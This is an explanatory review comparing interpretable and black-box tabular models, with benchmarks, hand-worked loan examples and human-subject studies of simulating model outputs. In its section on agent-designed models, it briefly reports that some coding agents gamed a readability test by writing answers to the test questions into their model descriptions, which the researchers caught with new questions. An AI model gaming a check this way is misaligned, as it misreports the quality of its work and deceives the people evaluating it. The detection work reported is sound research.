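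Later benchmarks also favour the pretrained networks. *Tabular Models Benchmark* (Kalelioğlu, updated October 2026) compares 13 models on 19 tables. On its rating scale, which differs from TabArena's, the network LimiX-2 scored 1503 and TabPFN-3.5 scored 1363, while LightGBM scored 673. Logistic regression scored 554, slightly ahead of XGBoost, a widely used boosted-tree method. *When trees still beat tabular foundation models* reports that the newer pretrained networks won about 83% of their comparisons on another benchmark, TabBench V2.

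Elo ratings depend on how often a model wins and ignore the margin, so these results don't refute Rudin's claim that simple models often give up little accuracy. A network that beat logistic regression by a tenth of a percentage point on every table would get a very high rating. But the results weaken Rudin's proposed rule if "equally well" is taken literally. A seller can now nearly always find a black box that does slightly better, and quickly, because TabPFN-3 needs no tuning. A workable rule would have to specify how large a difference counts.

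The benchmark may be unfair to interpretable models, which depend heavily on well-prepared features. Erickson and colleagues tested every model on the features as supplied, and they acknowledge that better features could change the ranking. In Rudin's electrical-grid project, preparing the features mattered more than the choice of algorithm. Better features could also help black-box models, so their effect on the accuracy gap is uncertain.

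An operator who received one readable formula would probably get somewhat less accuracy than the rating implies. Every model in the list except TabPFN-3 is a weighted combination of several versions with different settings, and averaging the probabilities from several logistic regressions does not produce another logistic regression.

### Readable models designed by AI agents

AI agents can now search for new types of interpretable model. In *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, a simple program for a predictive model and told them to improve both its accuracy and its readability. The agents repeatedly changed the code, tested the new model and recorded the results, producing 467 models. All the tasks involved predicting amounts from 65 tables, which the researchers cut to at most 1,000 rows each.

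Some of the new models were very accurate. The researchers ranked every model on every table and scaled the average ranks from 0 to 1, where lower is better. TabPFN-2.5 scored 0.16, and the best agent-designed model, HingeEBM, scored 0.19. The most readable existing models, including linear regression and a decision tree with eight end points, scored between 0.60 and 0.82.

To measure readability, Singh and colleagues gave a language model the printed description of each predictive model and asked it questions, including what the model would predict for a given input and how the prediction would change if the input changed. The language model answered 71% of the questions correctly for HingeEBM, 69% for linear regression and 17% for TabPFN-2.5. The researchers say they don't know how well these scores reflect what people can read. They also used 157 new questions to detect that some agents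 had written answers to the test questions into the printed descriptions.

HingeEBM has a more serious problem for an operator. Its calculation uses lines that bend, but the printed equation replaces each one with a single straight slope, so someone who works through the equation will get an approximation of the prediction. Rudin objects to added explanations for the same reason. The work suggests that agents can find accurate models that are easier to describe than TabPFN, but it doesn't yet show that a person could follow the exact calculation of the most accurate ones.

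### When only 200 people can get help

An interpretable model's small average loss of accuracy may fall almost entirely on a few cases. *Interpretable Companions for Black-Box Models* (Pan, Wang and Hara, 2020) pairs a black box with a list of rules, so that an operator can choose between the rule's answer and the black box's answer in each case. In a list that predicts juvenile delinquency, the first rule covers 83.7% of the children and is right 93.3% of the time, as often as the black box. The last rule covers only 2.6% of the children and is right 52.4% of the time, 19 percentage points less than the black box's 71.4%. Over the whole list, the rules are only about 1.1 points less accurate than the black box.

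The average can be even more misleading when an organisation can act on only a few cases. *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2020) describes a mental health outreach programme that could help 200 people at a time and a housing team that could inspect about 300 buildings a month. Such organisations work from the top of a list ranked by risk, so they need as many correct cases as possible among the first 200 or 300, and the order of the rest doesn't matter to them.

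In a hypothetical programme with 200 places, 500 of the 10,000 people on its records will have a crisis in the coming year. An interpretable model ranks 60 of those 500 among its top 200, while a black-box model ranks 80 of them that high.

If each person in the top 200 counts as a predicted crisis and everyone else as a predicted non-crisis, the interpretable model wrongly flags 140 people and misses 440, for 580 errors and 94.2% accuracy. The black box wrongly flags 120 and misses 420, for 540 errors and 94.6% accuracy. The difference in accuracy is 0.4 percentage points, but the black box correctly flags 20 more people in need, an increase of a third. A useless model that predicted no crises would be 95% accurate, higher than either.

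AUC, the measure in the pneumonia study, can also fail to show the difference. Here it depends on the ranking of 4.75 million pairs of people (500 × 9,500), each pairing someone who has a crisis with someone who doesn't. Suppose the interpretable model ranks the 20 extra people between places 201 and 400, and the black box produces the same list except that those 20 swap places with 20 false alarms from the top 200. Each swap corrects the order of fewer than 400 pairs, so all 20 together raise the AUC by less than 0.002.

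The programme should therefore compare the models by the number of correct cases in the top 200, which is close to what Amarasinghe and colleagues recommend. It should also train them on earlier years and test them on later ones, since people's circumstances and the agency's records change. One group of 200 is a small test, so using several would give a more reliable answer. If the gap of 20 people held up, the interpretable model could be the better choice only if reading it helped caseworkers replace at least 20 more false alarms with people who needed help than they could with the black box's list.

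### How much accuracy people would give up

Pan and colleagues also asked people how much accuracy they would give up for a rule they could read. They recruited 154 participants and removed ten who failed the validation questions. Most were students of computer science or business, and the rest were researchers in fields such as medicine and pharmacy. Each participant saw 12 predictions, drawn from data on income, credit and rearrest. For each one, they saw the estimated accuracy of a readable rule and a black box and chose between them.

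About 80% of participants accepted the rule when it was up to 4% less accurate than the black box. This loss is relative, so if the black box is right 80% of the time, a rule with a 4% loss is right 76.8% of the time. When the loss rose to 5%, another 20% or so of participants stopped choosing the rule. At least 30% still chose it at a loss of 25%, or 60% accuracy in the same example.

The researchers conclude that the person using the model should choose, since preferences differ so much. This is a drawback for a lender or a court, because two people with identical records could get different predictions if different officials handled their cases. The experiment also measured people's preferences but didn't test whether they understood the rules or made better decisions with them. No participant faced the consequences of a wrong prediction, so a hospital can't assume that its nurses or patients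 would accept the same loss of accuracy.

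## How much work is it to follow each model by hand?

A bank clerk with a pencil can work through a small decision tree in seconds, but would need more than a day for a modest deep network. An invented loan application shows where the extra work comes from. The applicant has missed 2 payments, has debts equal to 40% of income and earns 50 thousand a year. The clerk must first work out what each of four models predicts, which is called forward simulation. Then a corrected record shows 3 missed payments, and the clerk must work out each model's new prediction, which is a what-if task. The weights and cut-offs are also invented, so only the amount of work matters here.

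### Three models that take under a minute

The logistic regression adds up

z = −2 + 0.8 × missed payments + 0.03 × debt percentage − 0.02 × income

and converts z into a risk of default with the formula 1 / (1 + e^−z). For this applicant, z = −2 + 1.6 + 1.2 − 1.0 = −0.2, and the risk is 1 / (1 + e^0.2), or 45%. The clerk has done three multiplications and probably needed a calculator for the last step. The corrected record takes almost no extra work. One more missed payment adds its weight, 0.8, so z rises to 0.6 and the risk to 65%.

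If the bank refuses loans at a risk of 50% or more, the clerk can skip the last step, because the risk reaches 50% exactly when z reaches zero. The clerk can also easily see what would reverse a refusal. With 3 missed payments, z has to fall by more than 0.6, so the applicant would need debts below 20% of income or an income above 80 thousand.

A shortcut for estimating the change in risk is to divide a weight by 4, which gives the most that one extra unit of the feature can add to the probability. For a weight of 0.8, the example used in the blog Getting Genetics Done (2010), this gives 20 percentage points, and the applicant's risk did rise by about 20 points. The shortcut works best near 50%, where the effect is largest, as the course text *Predicted Change for a Continuous Explanatory Variable* shows. If the same applicant had a clean record, the first missed payment would raise the risk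 by only 13 points, from 14% to 27%.

The points score adds 2 points for each missed payment and 3 if debts exceed 35% of income, and subtracts 2 if income exceeds 45 thousand. The bank refuses at 6 or more. The applicant scores 4 + 3 − 2 = 5 and gets the loan, but a third missed payment would raise the score to 7 and lead to a refusal. *FasterRisk* (2022) notes that people can often work out without a calculator what would reverse a points score's decision. Here, reducing debts to 35% of income would lower the score from 7 to 4. A higher income would not change the score, because the applicant already gets the full deduction.

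Such a score is harder to build than to use. According to *FasterRisk*, finding the whole numbers that best fit a set of past cases is a computationally hard problem, so the analyst does this by computer and the clerk only has to use the finished score.

With the decision tree, the clerk first refuses anyone with 3 or more missed payments. Of the remaining applicants, the clerk approves those whose debts are at most 35% of income. If debts are higher, the clerk refuses applicants with incomes under 45 thousand and approves the rest. The applicant gets the loan after three comparisons. When the number of missed payments is corrected to 3, the clerk refuses the loan after one comparison, so the corrected case takes less work than the original. The clerk can also see that no change in debts or income would reverse that refusal.

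All three models approve the applicant with 2 missed payments and refuse the same applicant with 3, but the changes that would reverse the refusal differ from model to model. A clerk who has learned one model can't assume that another works the same way.

A path through a tree can also include facts that made no difference. The clerk checked the applicant's debts, but anyone with fewer than 3 missed payments and an income of at least 45 thousand gets the loan whatever they owe. This is easy to spot in a tree with four end points. For larger trees, *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) proved that finding the smallest set of facts that guarantees the answer is NP-complete. No known method therefore stays fast for every tree as trees grow, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The problem is easy for a weighted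 sum of yes-or-no features, because taking the features that contribute most to the answer is enough. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) also finds that some kinds of explanation take too much computation to be practical, even for trees and rule lists.

### A network with three hidden units

A very small network for the same loan has three hidden units, A, B and C, which sit between the features and the output. The clerk calculates each unit's weighted sum and replaces any negative sum with zero.

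| Unit | Total before the cut-off at zero | Value with 2 missed payments | Value with 3 missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 + 0.5 × missed payments + 0.05 × debt percentage − 0.02 × income | 1 | 1.5 |
| B | −5 + 2 × missed payments + 0.05 × debt percentage − 0.04 × income | 0 (total was −1) | 1 |
| C | −0.5 − 1 × missed payments − 0.05 × debt percentage + 0.1 × income | 0.5 | 0 (total was −0.5) |

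The clerk then combines the three values:

z = −0.6 + 0.6 × A + 0.3 × B − 0.4 × C.

With 2 missed payments, z = −0.6 + 0.6 + 0 − 0.2 = −0.2. With 3, z = −0.6 + 0.9 + 0.3 − 0 = 0.6. These give the same results as the regression, 45% and 65%, but each now takes 12 multiplications (9 for the hidden units and 3 for the output) instead of 3.

The two models agree on these cases but not on others. In the regression, another missed payment always adds 0.8 to z. In the network, a fourth would add 0.9, while the third would add 0.4 for someone with the same income but debts of only 10%.

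No single weight in the network shows these effects. Missed payments have weights of 0.5, 2 and −1 in units A, B and C. The −1 raises the risk when C is on, because it reduces C's total and C lowers the risk in the final sum. To find the effect of a missed payment, the clerk has to multiply each of these weights by its unit's weight in the final sum, which gives 0.3 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.4 for C. The clerk then adds the results for the units that are on, which are those with totals above zero. At 2 missed payments, A and C are on, so the effect is 0.7. At 3, A and B are on, so it is 0.9. B turns on and C turns off partway between 2 and 3, which is why z rose by 0.8. Which units are on also depends on debts and income, so the clerk can't find the effect of a missed payment without doing much of the calculation for that applicant.

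### One network, thousands of formulas

While the same units stay on, the network is an ordinary weighted sum. For the applicant with 2 missed payments, it simplifies to

z = −1 + 0.7 × missed payments + 0.05 × debt percentage − 0.052 × income.

*Model Validation Practice in Banking* (2024) therefore counts networks of this kind as locally interpretable without an added explanation. The formula is exact for this applicant, and software could print it next to the score. But for the corrected record, the formula gives 0.5 while the network gives 0.6, because the third missed payment changes which units are on. So a clerk could rely on the printed formula to check the present score, but not to answer every what-if question.

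Three units can be on or off in at most eight combinations, so this network has at most eight such formulas. Realistic networks have far more. In *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020) trained a network with four layers of 40 units on credit data from FICO. It applied 7,423 different formulas to about 7,900 borrowers, or nearly one formula each. Even a home-loan network with two layers of five units had 62 formulas.

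Many of these formulas were unnecessary. When the researchers merged similar formulas in the FICO network and refitted the result, they were left with a single logistic regression. Over 100 runs, the merged models averaged between one and two formulas and had an average AUC of 0.805, compared with 0.800 for the original networks. The home-loan network shrank to three formulas and also predicted slightly better. However, the merged version still used the original network to determine which formula applied to a borrower, so a clerk would need software for that step.

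### How the work grows

The loan models have only three features. The table below shows the work for larger models, assuming each multiplication or comparison takes 5 seconds and everything else, including addition, takes no time.

| Model | Steps for one case | Time for one case | Extra time if one feature changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression with 100 features | 100 multiplications | 8 minutes | 5 seconds |
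| Decision tree of depth 10 | 10 comparisons | 50 seconds | up to 50 seconds |
| Forest of 500 such trees | 5,000 comparisons | 7 hours | up to 7 hours |
| Network with 100 features and two layers of 100 units | 20,100 multiplications | 28 hours | up to 14 hours |

The network needs 100 × 100 multiplications for its first layer, another 100 × 100 for its second and 100 for the output. Doubling both the number of features and the width of the layers roughly quadruples the work, to 111 hours. Doubling the number of features in a regression only doubles the work. A tree with ten questions on every path can have 1,024 end points, and adding an eleventh question to every path would double that number but add only 5 seconds to each case.

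The last column matters most to someone checking a corrected record. Correcting one feature changes only one term in a regression, however many features there are. In the network, it can change all 100 units in the first layer. The clerk can update each unit's total in one step but must then redo the whole second layer, which brings the work to about 10,200 steps. In a forest, the clerk can skip any tree whose path for this applicant never tests the changed feature.

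The ranking of models can depend on what is counted. *Learning Optimal Fair Decision Trees* (Jo, Aghaei and colleagues, 2022) counts the numbers or tree nodes a model needs to make a prediction. On a German credit dataset, the count is 15 for a tree of depth 3, 20 for logistic regression, 329 for a tree grown by a standard method, 2,100 for a network with one hidden layer and 17,956 for a forest of 100 trees. The forest's count is more than eight times the network's, but it includes every node in every tree, and an applicant follows only one path through each. If the paths averaged ten comparisons, one prediction from the forest would take about 1,000 steps, fewer than the network's 2,100. This count is better suited to someone reviewing a whole model than to an operator with one case.

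Finding the smallest change that would reverse an answer can take much more work than testing a given change. Barceló and colleagues studied this problem for models with yes-or-no features. For a weighted sum, a person can rank the features by how far changing each one would push the total towards the opposite answer, then change them in that order until the answer flips. For a tree, a fast method works back from the end points. For networks, the problem is NP-complete. There are 166,750 ways to change up to three of 100 yes-or-no features, which a computer could test quickly, but more than 19 trillion ways to change up to ten. These results are for the worst case, and software may find an answer much sooner for a particular network.

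### Is 5 seconds a step realistic?

Five seconds is about right for simple arithmetic. *Arithmetic on Your Phone* (Zimmerman, Shalom and colleagues, 2016) analysed the results of an arithmetic game with 513 users, and its fitted line gives 4.4 seconds for 7 × 8. A product such as 0.083 × 37.4 would take most people much longer without a calculator, and adding up the results also takes time. Slack and colleagues planned to use up to ten features in their experiment on following models by hand, but pilot participants took so long that the researchers reduced the maximum to five.

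People also make mistakes, which a time estimate ignores. In Han, Yang and colleagues' *Memory Updating and Mental Arithmetic* (2016), 47 participants, mostly students at a university in Taiwan, multiplied numbers in their heads. They got 92% of problems right when multiplying a two-digit number by a one-digit number, but only 60% when both numbers had two digits. Paper and a calculator would help, but even a clerk who got 99% of steps right would have only a 37% chance of completing 100 multiplications without an error, compared with 90% for the ten comparisons in a tree. A small error in one product usually changes a regression's total only slightly, but one wrong turn in a tree can lead to the opposite answer.

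### Shortcuts

The step counts assume that the operator carries out the whole calculation, which is often unnecessary. Suppose a regression has 100 features, the ten largest terms and the starting number add up to 1.5, and the other 90 terms together can't move the total by more than 1. Then z must be above zero, and the clerk knows this after ten multiplications, or 50 seconds, instead of 8 minutes. This works only if someone has already calculated the limit of 1 and told the clerk which terms to use.

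Picking out the largest weights is less reliable than picking out the largest terms. In the loan regression, the weight for income is only −0.02, compared with 0.8 for missed payments, but income is measured in thousands and takes 1.0 off this applicant's total, more than one missed payment adds. An operator who reads only the weights needs to know each feature's units and how much it usually varies.

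Forests offer fewer shortcuts, but they can be made smaller. Following five trees of depth 10 by hand would take about 4 minutes, compared with 7 hours for the larger forest. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) also finds that computers can efficiently produce several kinds of explanation for a small number of trees, but not for a small number of linear models.

People can also predict a model's output by recognising a pattern, without doing any of its arithmetic. Almost anyone can guess that a good image classifier will label a photograph of a dog "dog", although its network may perform billions of multiplications. A loan officer who has seen hundreds of scores may know that 3 missed payments usually mean a refusal. Forward simulation can therefore be easy for a model that nobody could follow by hand. But the person who guesses "dog" is judging the photograph themselves,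 so the guess will tend to be wrong when the network makes a mistake that a person wouldn't make.

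## Which models can people predict best, and how long do they take?

When people can see the whole model, they predict a decision tree's output more reliably than a logistic regression's, and a small neural network's least reliably. But when they only have to guess the output for a familiar kind of case, they do about as well with a black box as with an interpretable model. These findings come from three experiments, and most of the apparent disagreement between them arises because they gave people very different tasks.

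### Calculating an output with a worksheet

The estimates for the loan models assumed a clerk who knew the procedure and made no mistakes. Slack and colleagues tested how well ordinary people do. They used Prolific, a website for paid research participants, to recruit 1,000 people with at least a high school education. They analysed the answers of the 930 who passed a simple addition check and said they had made a full effort.

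Each participant worked with a decision tree, a logistic regression and a neural network, in random order. The researchers invented the data and named the features with letters (a, b, c), so participants couldn't rely on outside knowledge. The models had two, three or five features.

Participants saw the tree as a flow chart. For the regression, they got a worksheet with a blank for each product and for the total, plus instructions for typing the last step into Google's search bar. For the network, they got a similar worksheet for each unit. After working out whether the model's output was yes or no, participants saw the same case with one feature changed and gave the new output. They could look at their earlier working for the regression and the network, but they got no new blanks to fill in. Someone who guessed would get about half the answers right on either task, and both answers right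 in about a quarter of the pairs.

| Correct answers, out of 930 | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | 717 (77%) | 592 (64%) | 556 (60%) |
| What-if task | 719 (77%) | 579 (62%) | 499 (54%) |
| Both | 594 (64%) | 425 (46%) | 337 (36%) |

The tree's lead over both other models was statistically significant on every measure. The regression's small lead over the network in forward simulation was not significant, possibly because the two worksheets looked so alike. On the what-if task, the network score was no better than guessing.

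These percentages overstate how many participants could work out the answers. If everyone who couldn't work out an answer guessed with a 50% chance of being right, a score of 77% would mean that 54% worked it out and half of the remaining 46% guessed correctly. The same calculation gives 27% for the regression and 20% for the network in forward simulation, and 7% for the network on the what-if task. The correction is rough, since a person who makes an arithmetic mistake isn't guessing, but it suggests that most people could not reliably run even a five-feature regression from a worksheet.

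People also did worse on the what-if question for the regression than the loan example would suggest, given how little work a corrected feature adds. Of the 592 people who got the first answer right, only 72% also got the second right. The figure was 83% for the tree, where people could follow the chart again, and 61% for the network.

The networks were tiny. The paper's text describes one hidden layer of three units, but its sample worksheet has two such layers. A case with five features would need 18 multiplications with one layer and 27 with two, compared with 20,100 for the larger network in the hand-worked estimates. So the experiment probably shows the best that people could do with a neural network, and real ones would be far harder.

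### Operations and minutes

Slack and colleagues wanted a measure of work that would apply to every type of model. Their operation count is the number of arithmetic and true-or-false steps a computer program performs when it runs the model on one case. At each question in a tree, the program fetches a value, checks whether it has reached an end point, and makes the comparison that picks a branch. With these three operations per question and two more at the end point, a case that passes through 5 questions takes 17 operations, and one that passes through 10 takes 32.

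Participants took longer as the operation count rose. They spent noticeably more time simulating the network than the other two models, and some needed more than 30 minutes. They had at most 27 multiplications to do, so that is over a minute for each, compared with the 5 seconds assumed in the hand-worked estimates. Some of the time went to additions, reading and perhaps interruptions, since participants worked online with no time limit. The researchers suspect that participants kept going because they feared losing their payment; a nurse with other patients waiting would have stopped much sooner.

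For every model, people answered the what-if question much faster than the first one, apparently because they estimated the effect of the change instead of redoing the calculation. The 54% score for the network therefore measures how well people can judge a change from their earlier calculations. With new blank forms and another half hour, some would probably have done better.

The operation count predicted accuracy less well than it predicted time. Accuracy clearly fell as trees took more operations, but it showed no clear trend for the regressions and networks. This may be because their operation counts covered a narrow range or because some participants never understood the arithmetic tasks.

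People consistently failed with the largest networks, and the researchers suggest that nobody may be able to follow a model with more than about 100 operations. This limit is tentative because the experiment included no other type of model with as many operations as the largest networks. A tree would need a path of about 33 questions to reach 100 operations. The failures could therefore come from the number of operations or from something else about networks.

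The count also treats all operations as equal. Checking whether 40 is more than 35 counts as much as multiplying −218 by 0.2, which takes most people far longer. The count is therefore more useful for comparing the difficulty of two trees than for comparing a tree with a regression.

### Guessing about students and houses

Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, used real data and participants who knew the subject. Some of their models predicted whether Portuguese students would fail their final year of high school, and the others predicted whether houses in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000. The researchers recruited 168 people who work in schools for the student models and 168 who work in property rental and leasing for the housing models.

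The study compared four systems in each subject area. The two interpretable ones were a decision tree and a linear regression, which adds up weighted features and here gave a yes or no according to a cut-off. The two black boxes were a random forest and the same forest with explanations from SHAP, a method that estimates how far each feature pushed an output up or down. Every participant saw one interpretable system and one black box, in random order. The analysis covers 160 observations of each kind of system in each subject area.

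All participants read an overview that described the system and listed the features that mattered most to it overall. The tree group also saw the tree's diagram, the regression group saw the formula, and the SHAP group saw the SHAP charts. The plain forest group saw only the overview. Participants then predicted the system's output for one student or house. For another, they saw the output and named the feature that was most important to the system overall.

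Neither task showed a statistically significant difference between interpretable models and black boxes. Bell and colleagues conclude that users may understand a black box as easily as an interpretable model. They add that people can learn what a system does without learning how it works, just as they can operate a television without knowing how it produces a picture.

They also report that participants predicted outputs best with a black box (the plain forest for students and the forest with SHAP for houses). Their statistical tests give this claim little support. For students, no system differed significantly from the tree. For houses, people did significantly worse with the plain forest than with the tree, and better with the forest with SHAP, but not significantly so. Each person made only one prediction per system, so the experiment could easily have missed a gap of several percentage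 points. The results are good evidence against a large advantage for interpretable models on this task, but they don't establish that the two kinds of model are equally easy to predict.

Participants found the interpretable systems significantly more confusing. Among those who answered about students, 53% of those shown the regression formula said they were confused, compared with 38% for the forest with SHAP, 27% for the tree and 20% for the plain forest. People who felt confused were much worse at predicting outputs, except with the plain forest. Bell and colleagues suspect information overload, since the plain forest gave people the least to read. But people who did not feel confused predicted best when they had more information than the plain forest gave, so the formula and diagrams may have helped those who could use them.

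The whole survey took an average of 8 minutes 50 seconds for the students and 10 minutes 14 seconds for the houses. That leaves about 5 minutes for each system, including the instructions, both tasks and an eight-item questionnaire.

### The first question in a tree

The tree did worst when participants had to name the most important feature. The table shows how many people gave the most common answer for each system.

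| System | Students | Houses |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | first-year grade, 65 of 83 (78%) | size of living area, 30 of 76 (39%) |
| Linear regression | first-year grade, 72 of 77 (94%) | house grade, 71 of 84 (85%) |
| Random forest | first-year grade, 60 of 69 (87%) | house grade, 45 of 72 (63%) |
| Random forest with SHAP | first-year grade, 87 of 91 (96%) | house grade, 75 of 88 (85%) |

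People split almost evenly among three features when answering about the housing tree, so at most 39% can have been right. Bell and colleagues found that people tended to pick the feature in the tree's first question or one near the bottom of the diagram, although the overview had shown them which features mattered most.

The usual measures of a feature's importance add up the contribution of every question that uses it. The feature in a tree's first question seems a natural choice for the most important because every case has to pass that question, but a later feature can contribute more in total. Suppose a tree first asks about living area, which prevents 50 errors. It then asks about house grade on both branches, which prevents 40 errors on one and 30 on the other. House grade is more important because it prevents 70 errors in total, compared with 50 for living area.

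This mistake would matter to an official who wants to know what a model mostly relies on, for instance to judge whether it gives too much weight to one factor. It matters less for understanding a single output, because the path for that case shows which questions led to it. Some participants apparently had the single case in mind. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that showing people one student or house and then asking about the whole system confused some of them, so the scores are probably too low.

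### Rules and weights, seen and remembered

Bin Rawshan and colleagues compared weights with tree rules as explanations added to a separate model, a small neural network that participants never saw. Participants saw one of two imitations of the network, a set of weights or a decision tree, and had to predict the network's output. On the test cases, each imitation agreed with the network 90% of the time, so someone who followed it perfectly would score 90%.

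The network sorted either wines or mushrooms into "Type 1" and "Type 2", using a few features such as alcohol content. The 340 participants saw weights, a tree, or a random mixture of the two. Each made 40 predictions, half with the explanation on the screen and half without, and learned the network's output after every one. They then did 40 what-if tasks without feedback, moving a slider for one feature just far enough to reverse the output. The session took 51 minutes on average, or less than 40 seconds per case.

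The researchers excluded another 300 people who failed a short test on how to read the display, so almost half of those who started never reached the main experiment. An employer who gave staff the same display after an equally short tutorial could expect many of them to misread it.

People predicted outputs more accurately when they could see the tree. For mushrooms, they got 78.7% right with the tree on the screen and 63.9% without it. For wine, they got 74.8% and 63.9%. People who had learned the weights did about equally well with and without them on the screen, which the researchers take as a sign that weights are easier to remember. On wine, the weights group got 72.3% right from memory, compared with 63.9% for the tree group.

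The mushroom results make this advantage look smaller. With the weights on the screen, people scored only 65.6%, barely more than the tree group scored from memory, so they had little accuracy to lose when the weights disappeared. The researchers think the tree suited the mushroom data better because the mushrooms' features were less linearly related to the output.

People did better with weights on the what-if task for wine, where they reversed the network's output in 43.6% of cases, compared with 26.8% for the tree. On mushrooms there was no significant difference. These scores are not directly comparable with the much higher what-if scores of Slack and colleagues, whose participants could get half the answers right by guessing.

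### How people choose a method

To find out how people reach their answers, Bin Rawshan and colleagues first asked 24 students to think aloud during the same tasks. Some students given weights did rough multiplication and addition. Others ignored the exact numbers and noted only which features were high and which way each pushed the output. Students given a tree followed a path through it.

For the what-if task, some students calculated backwards from the total to find the change they needed. Others judged the change by eye, or changed a feature enough to cross a cut-off in the tree. Students with either display sometimes repeated a change they had made to an earlier case. The researchers counted seven methods, three for forward simulation and four for what-if tasks.

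They then built a computer model of how a person chooses among these methods. The simulated person gives each method a value:

value = chance of a correct answer − γ × time in seconds.

The number γ (gamma) is how much accuracy a person would give up to save one second. In the wine simulations with the explanation on the screen, following the tree took 8.7 seconds and was right 72.1% of the time, while judging the weights by eye took 11.2 seconds and was right 75.5% of the time. Using the weights adds 3.4 percentage points of accuracy for an extra 2.5 seconds, or about 1.4 points a second. A person who would give up 1 point of accuracy to save a second should therefore use the weights, and one who would give up 2 should follow the tree.

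The time for each method includes 1 second for each item the simulated person reads, 2 seconds for each calculation, and time to decide, which grows when the evidence is mixed. For a person who multiplies and adds, the strength of the evidence is the size of the total divided by the sum of the sizes of its parts. If one feature contributes +3 and another −1, the total is 2 and the parts add up to 4, so the strength is 0.5. If the second contributes −2.8 instead, the strength falls to about 0.03, and the person takes longer and makes more mistakes. In the simulation, people also recall facts more easily if they have used them often and recently, and a person who can't recall a tree's cut-off may be unable to follow the rest of the path.

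After the researchers fitted γ and two other numbers to each participant, the simulated scores typically differed from the real ones by 1.8 percentage points on forward simulation tasks and 5.5 points on what-if tasks. This fit makes the account plausible but doesn't prove that people choose this way, since a model with several adjustable numbers for each person can fit many patterns. The times are also simulated, so they don't measure how long a real official would need.

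The simulated person repeated an earlier change in about 43% of what-if cases with the tree, which is quick but usually wrong. This may explain why people with the tree had such low what-if scores.

The simulations also suggest that the wine tree caused some of the failures. When the simulated person pushed a feature across one of the tree's cut-offs, the tree's output changed 61% of the time, but the network's changed only 33% of the time. For people who calculated backwards from the weights, the figures were much closer, at 57% and 47%. The tree's cut-offs were evidently in the wrong places, so many of the failed changes would have worked if the tree had been the actual model instead of an imitation. The result is therefore weak evidence that operators would find what-if questions harder with a real decision tree than with a real regression.

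### Why the experiments disagree

The three experiments agree more about trees and weights than their conclusions suggest. In forward simulation with the model on display, Slack and colleagues found a clear advantage for trees over regressions. Bell and colleagues found the same advantage on housing data, but on student data the difference, though in the same direction, was too small to be significant. Bin Rawshan and colleagues found that trees had the advantage on mushroom data. A visible tree of modest size is probably the easiest of these models to predict from. Weights had the advantage on the wine data, when people had to work from memory or reverse the output of a different model.

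Bin Rawshan and colleagues note that earlier comparisons also differed on whether rules or weights were better for forward simulation. For example, *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) found that LIME, which uses a set of weights to describe a black box's behaviour near one case, helped people with both forward simulation and what-if tasks on tabular data.

The experiments disagree more seriously about black boxes, because they presented the models in opposite ways. Slack and colleagues showed people every weight in the network and asked them to do the arithmetic. The network was a black box only in that its calculation was hard to follow. Bell and colleagues hid the forest's calculation, so their participants had to guess, helped by a list of the most important features and their own knowledge of schools or houses. A teacher who sees that a student had very low grades in the first year can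 guess that the system will predict failure, whatever type of model it is. Slack and colleagues called their features a, b and c, so their participants could not use such knowledge.

People can guess a model's output when the model behaves as they would sensibly expect. Neither experiment tested whether people could predict outputs that would surprise them, such as the pneumonia model's low risk for patients with asthma. A doctor would probably guess wrongly that the model rates asthma as dangerous, but could get it right after reading the negative weight in the logistic regression. So Bell and colleagues' results could hold for ordinary cases while interpretable models keep an advantage in the cases where a mistake is most likely.

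Participants in the study by Bin Rawshan and colleagues had an imitation of the network to read, and they also saw the network's actual output after each of 40 predictions. Some of what they appeared to remember about the weights may have come from those examples. An official who sees a score every day also learns from examples, but participants in the other two experiments had hardly any.

### Which task is closer to an operator's job?

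Asking people to calculate a model's output is the right test when the users are defence lawyers checking a client's score or clerks correcting a record by hand. They need the exact answer and may have an hour to find it. For them, the results favour a small decision tree and suggest that someone else should check any regression they work out on paper.

Most operators have no reason to calculate a model's output, because it is already on the screen. *Sibyl* (2021) describes a Colorado county where a team of child welfare screeners receives a model's risk score with each report of possible abuse or neglect. The team discusses the report for one or two minutes, then decides whether to investigate. In that time they could follow a short path through a decision tree, but they could hardly fill in a worksheet while also discussing the case.

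Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied transcripts of caseworkers' discussions to see how they used risk scores. The caseworkers paid attention to very high or very low scores and disregarded those in the middle of the range. When they disagreed with a score, they said this was because the algorithm put too much emphasis on historical data and particular risk factors.

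An operator's work is more like guessing a score after seeing many examples than calculating one. An operator who has learned what score to expect can notice a surprising one and look at the case again. The caseworkers' objections also depend on knowing what the model relies on, which Bell and colleagues tested by asking for the most important feature. An operator who mistakes the first feature in a decision tree for the most important one could dismiss a sound score for a bad reason.

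But people who can guess a model's output well don't necessarily use the model well once they can see the output. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested both abilities with the same material. People looked at photographs of meals, and the question was whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. A simulated AI system, which was right 75% of the time, came with an explanation that either showed four similar meals or listed the ingredients the system had recognised.

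In the first experiment, which tested forward simulation, 183 people predicted the system's answer from the explanation. They were right 64% of the time, whether the explanation showed similar meals or listed ingredients. In the second, a different group saw the system's answer and made their own decision about the meal. When the system was wrong, the 65 people who saw explanations decided correctly 63% of the time with similar meals and 48% of the time with ingredient lists, a difference that did not appear in the first experiment.

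People's preferences were also a poor guide to which explanations helped them make good decisions. Most of those who predicted the system's answers preferred the similar meals, while most of those who made their own decisions preferred the ingredient lists, even though those lists made them more likely to repeat the system's errors. So participants' reported confusion over the regression formula doesn't show that a hospital or court should avoid formulas.

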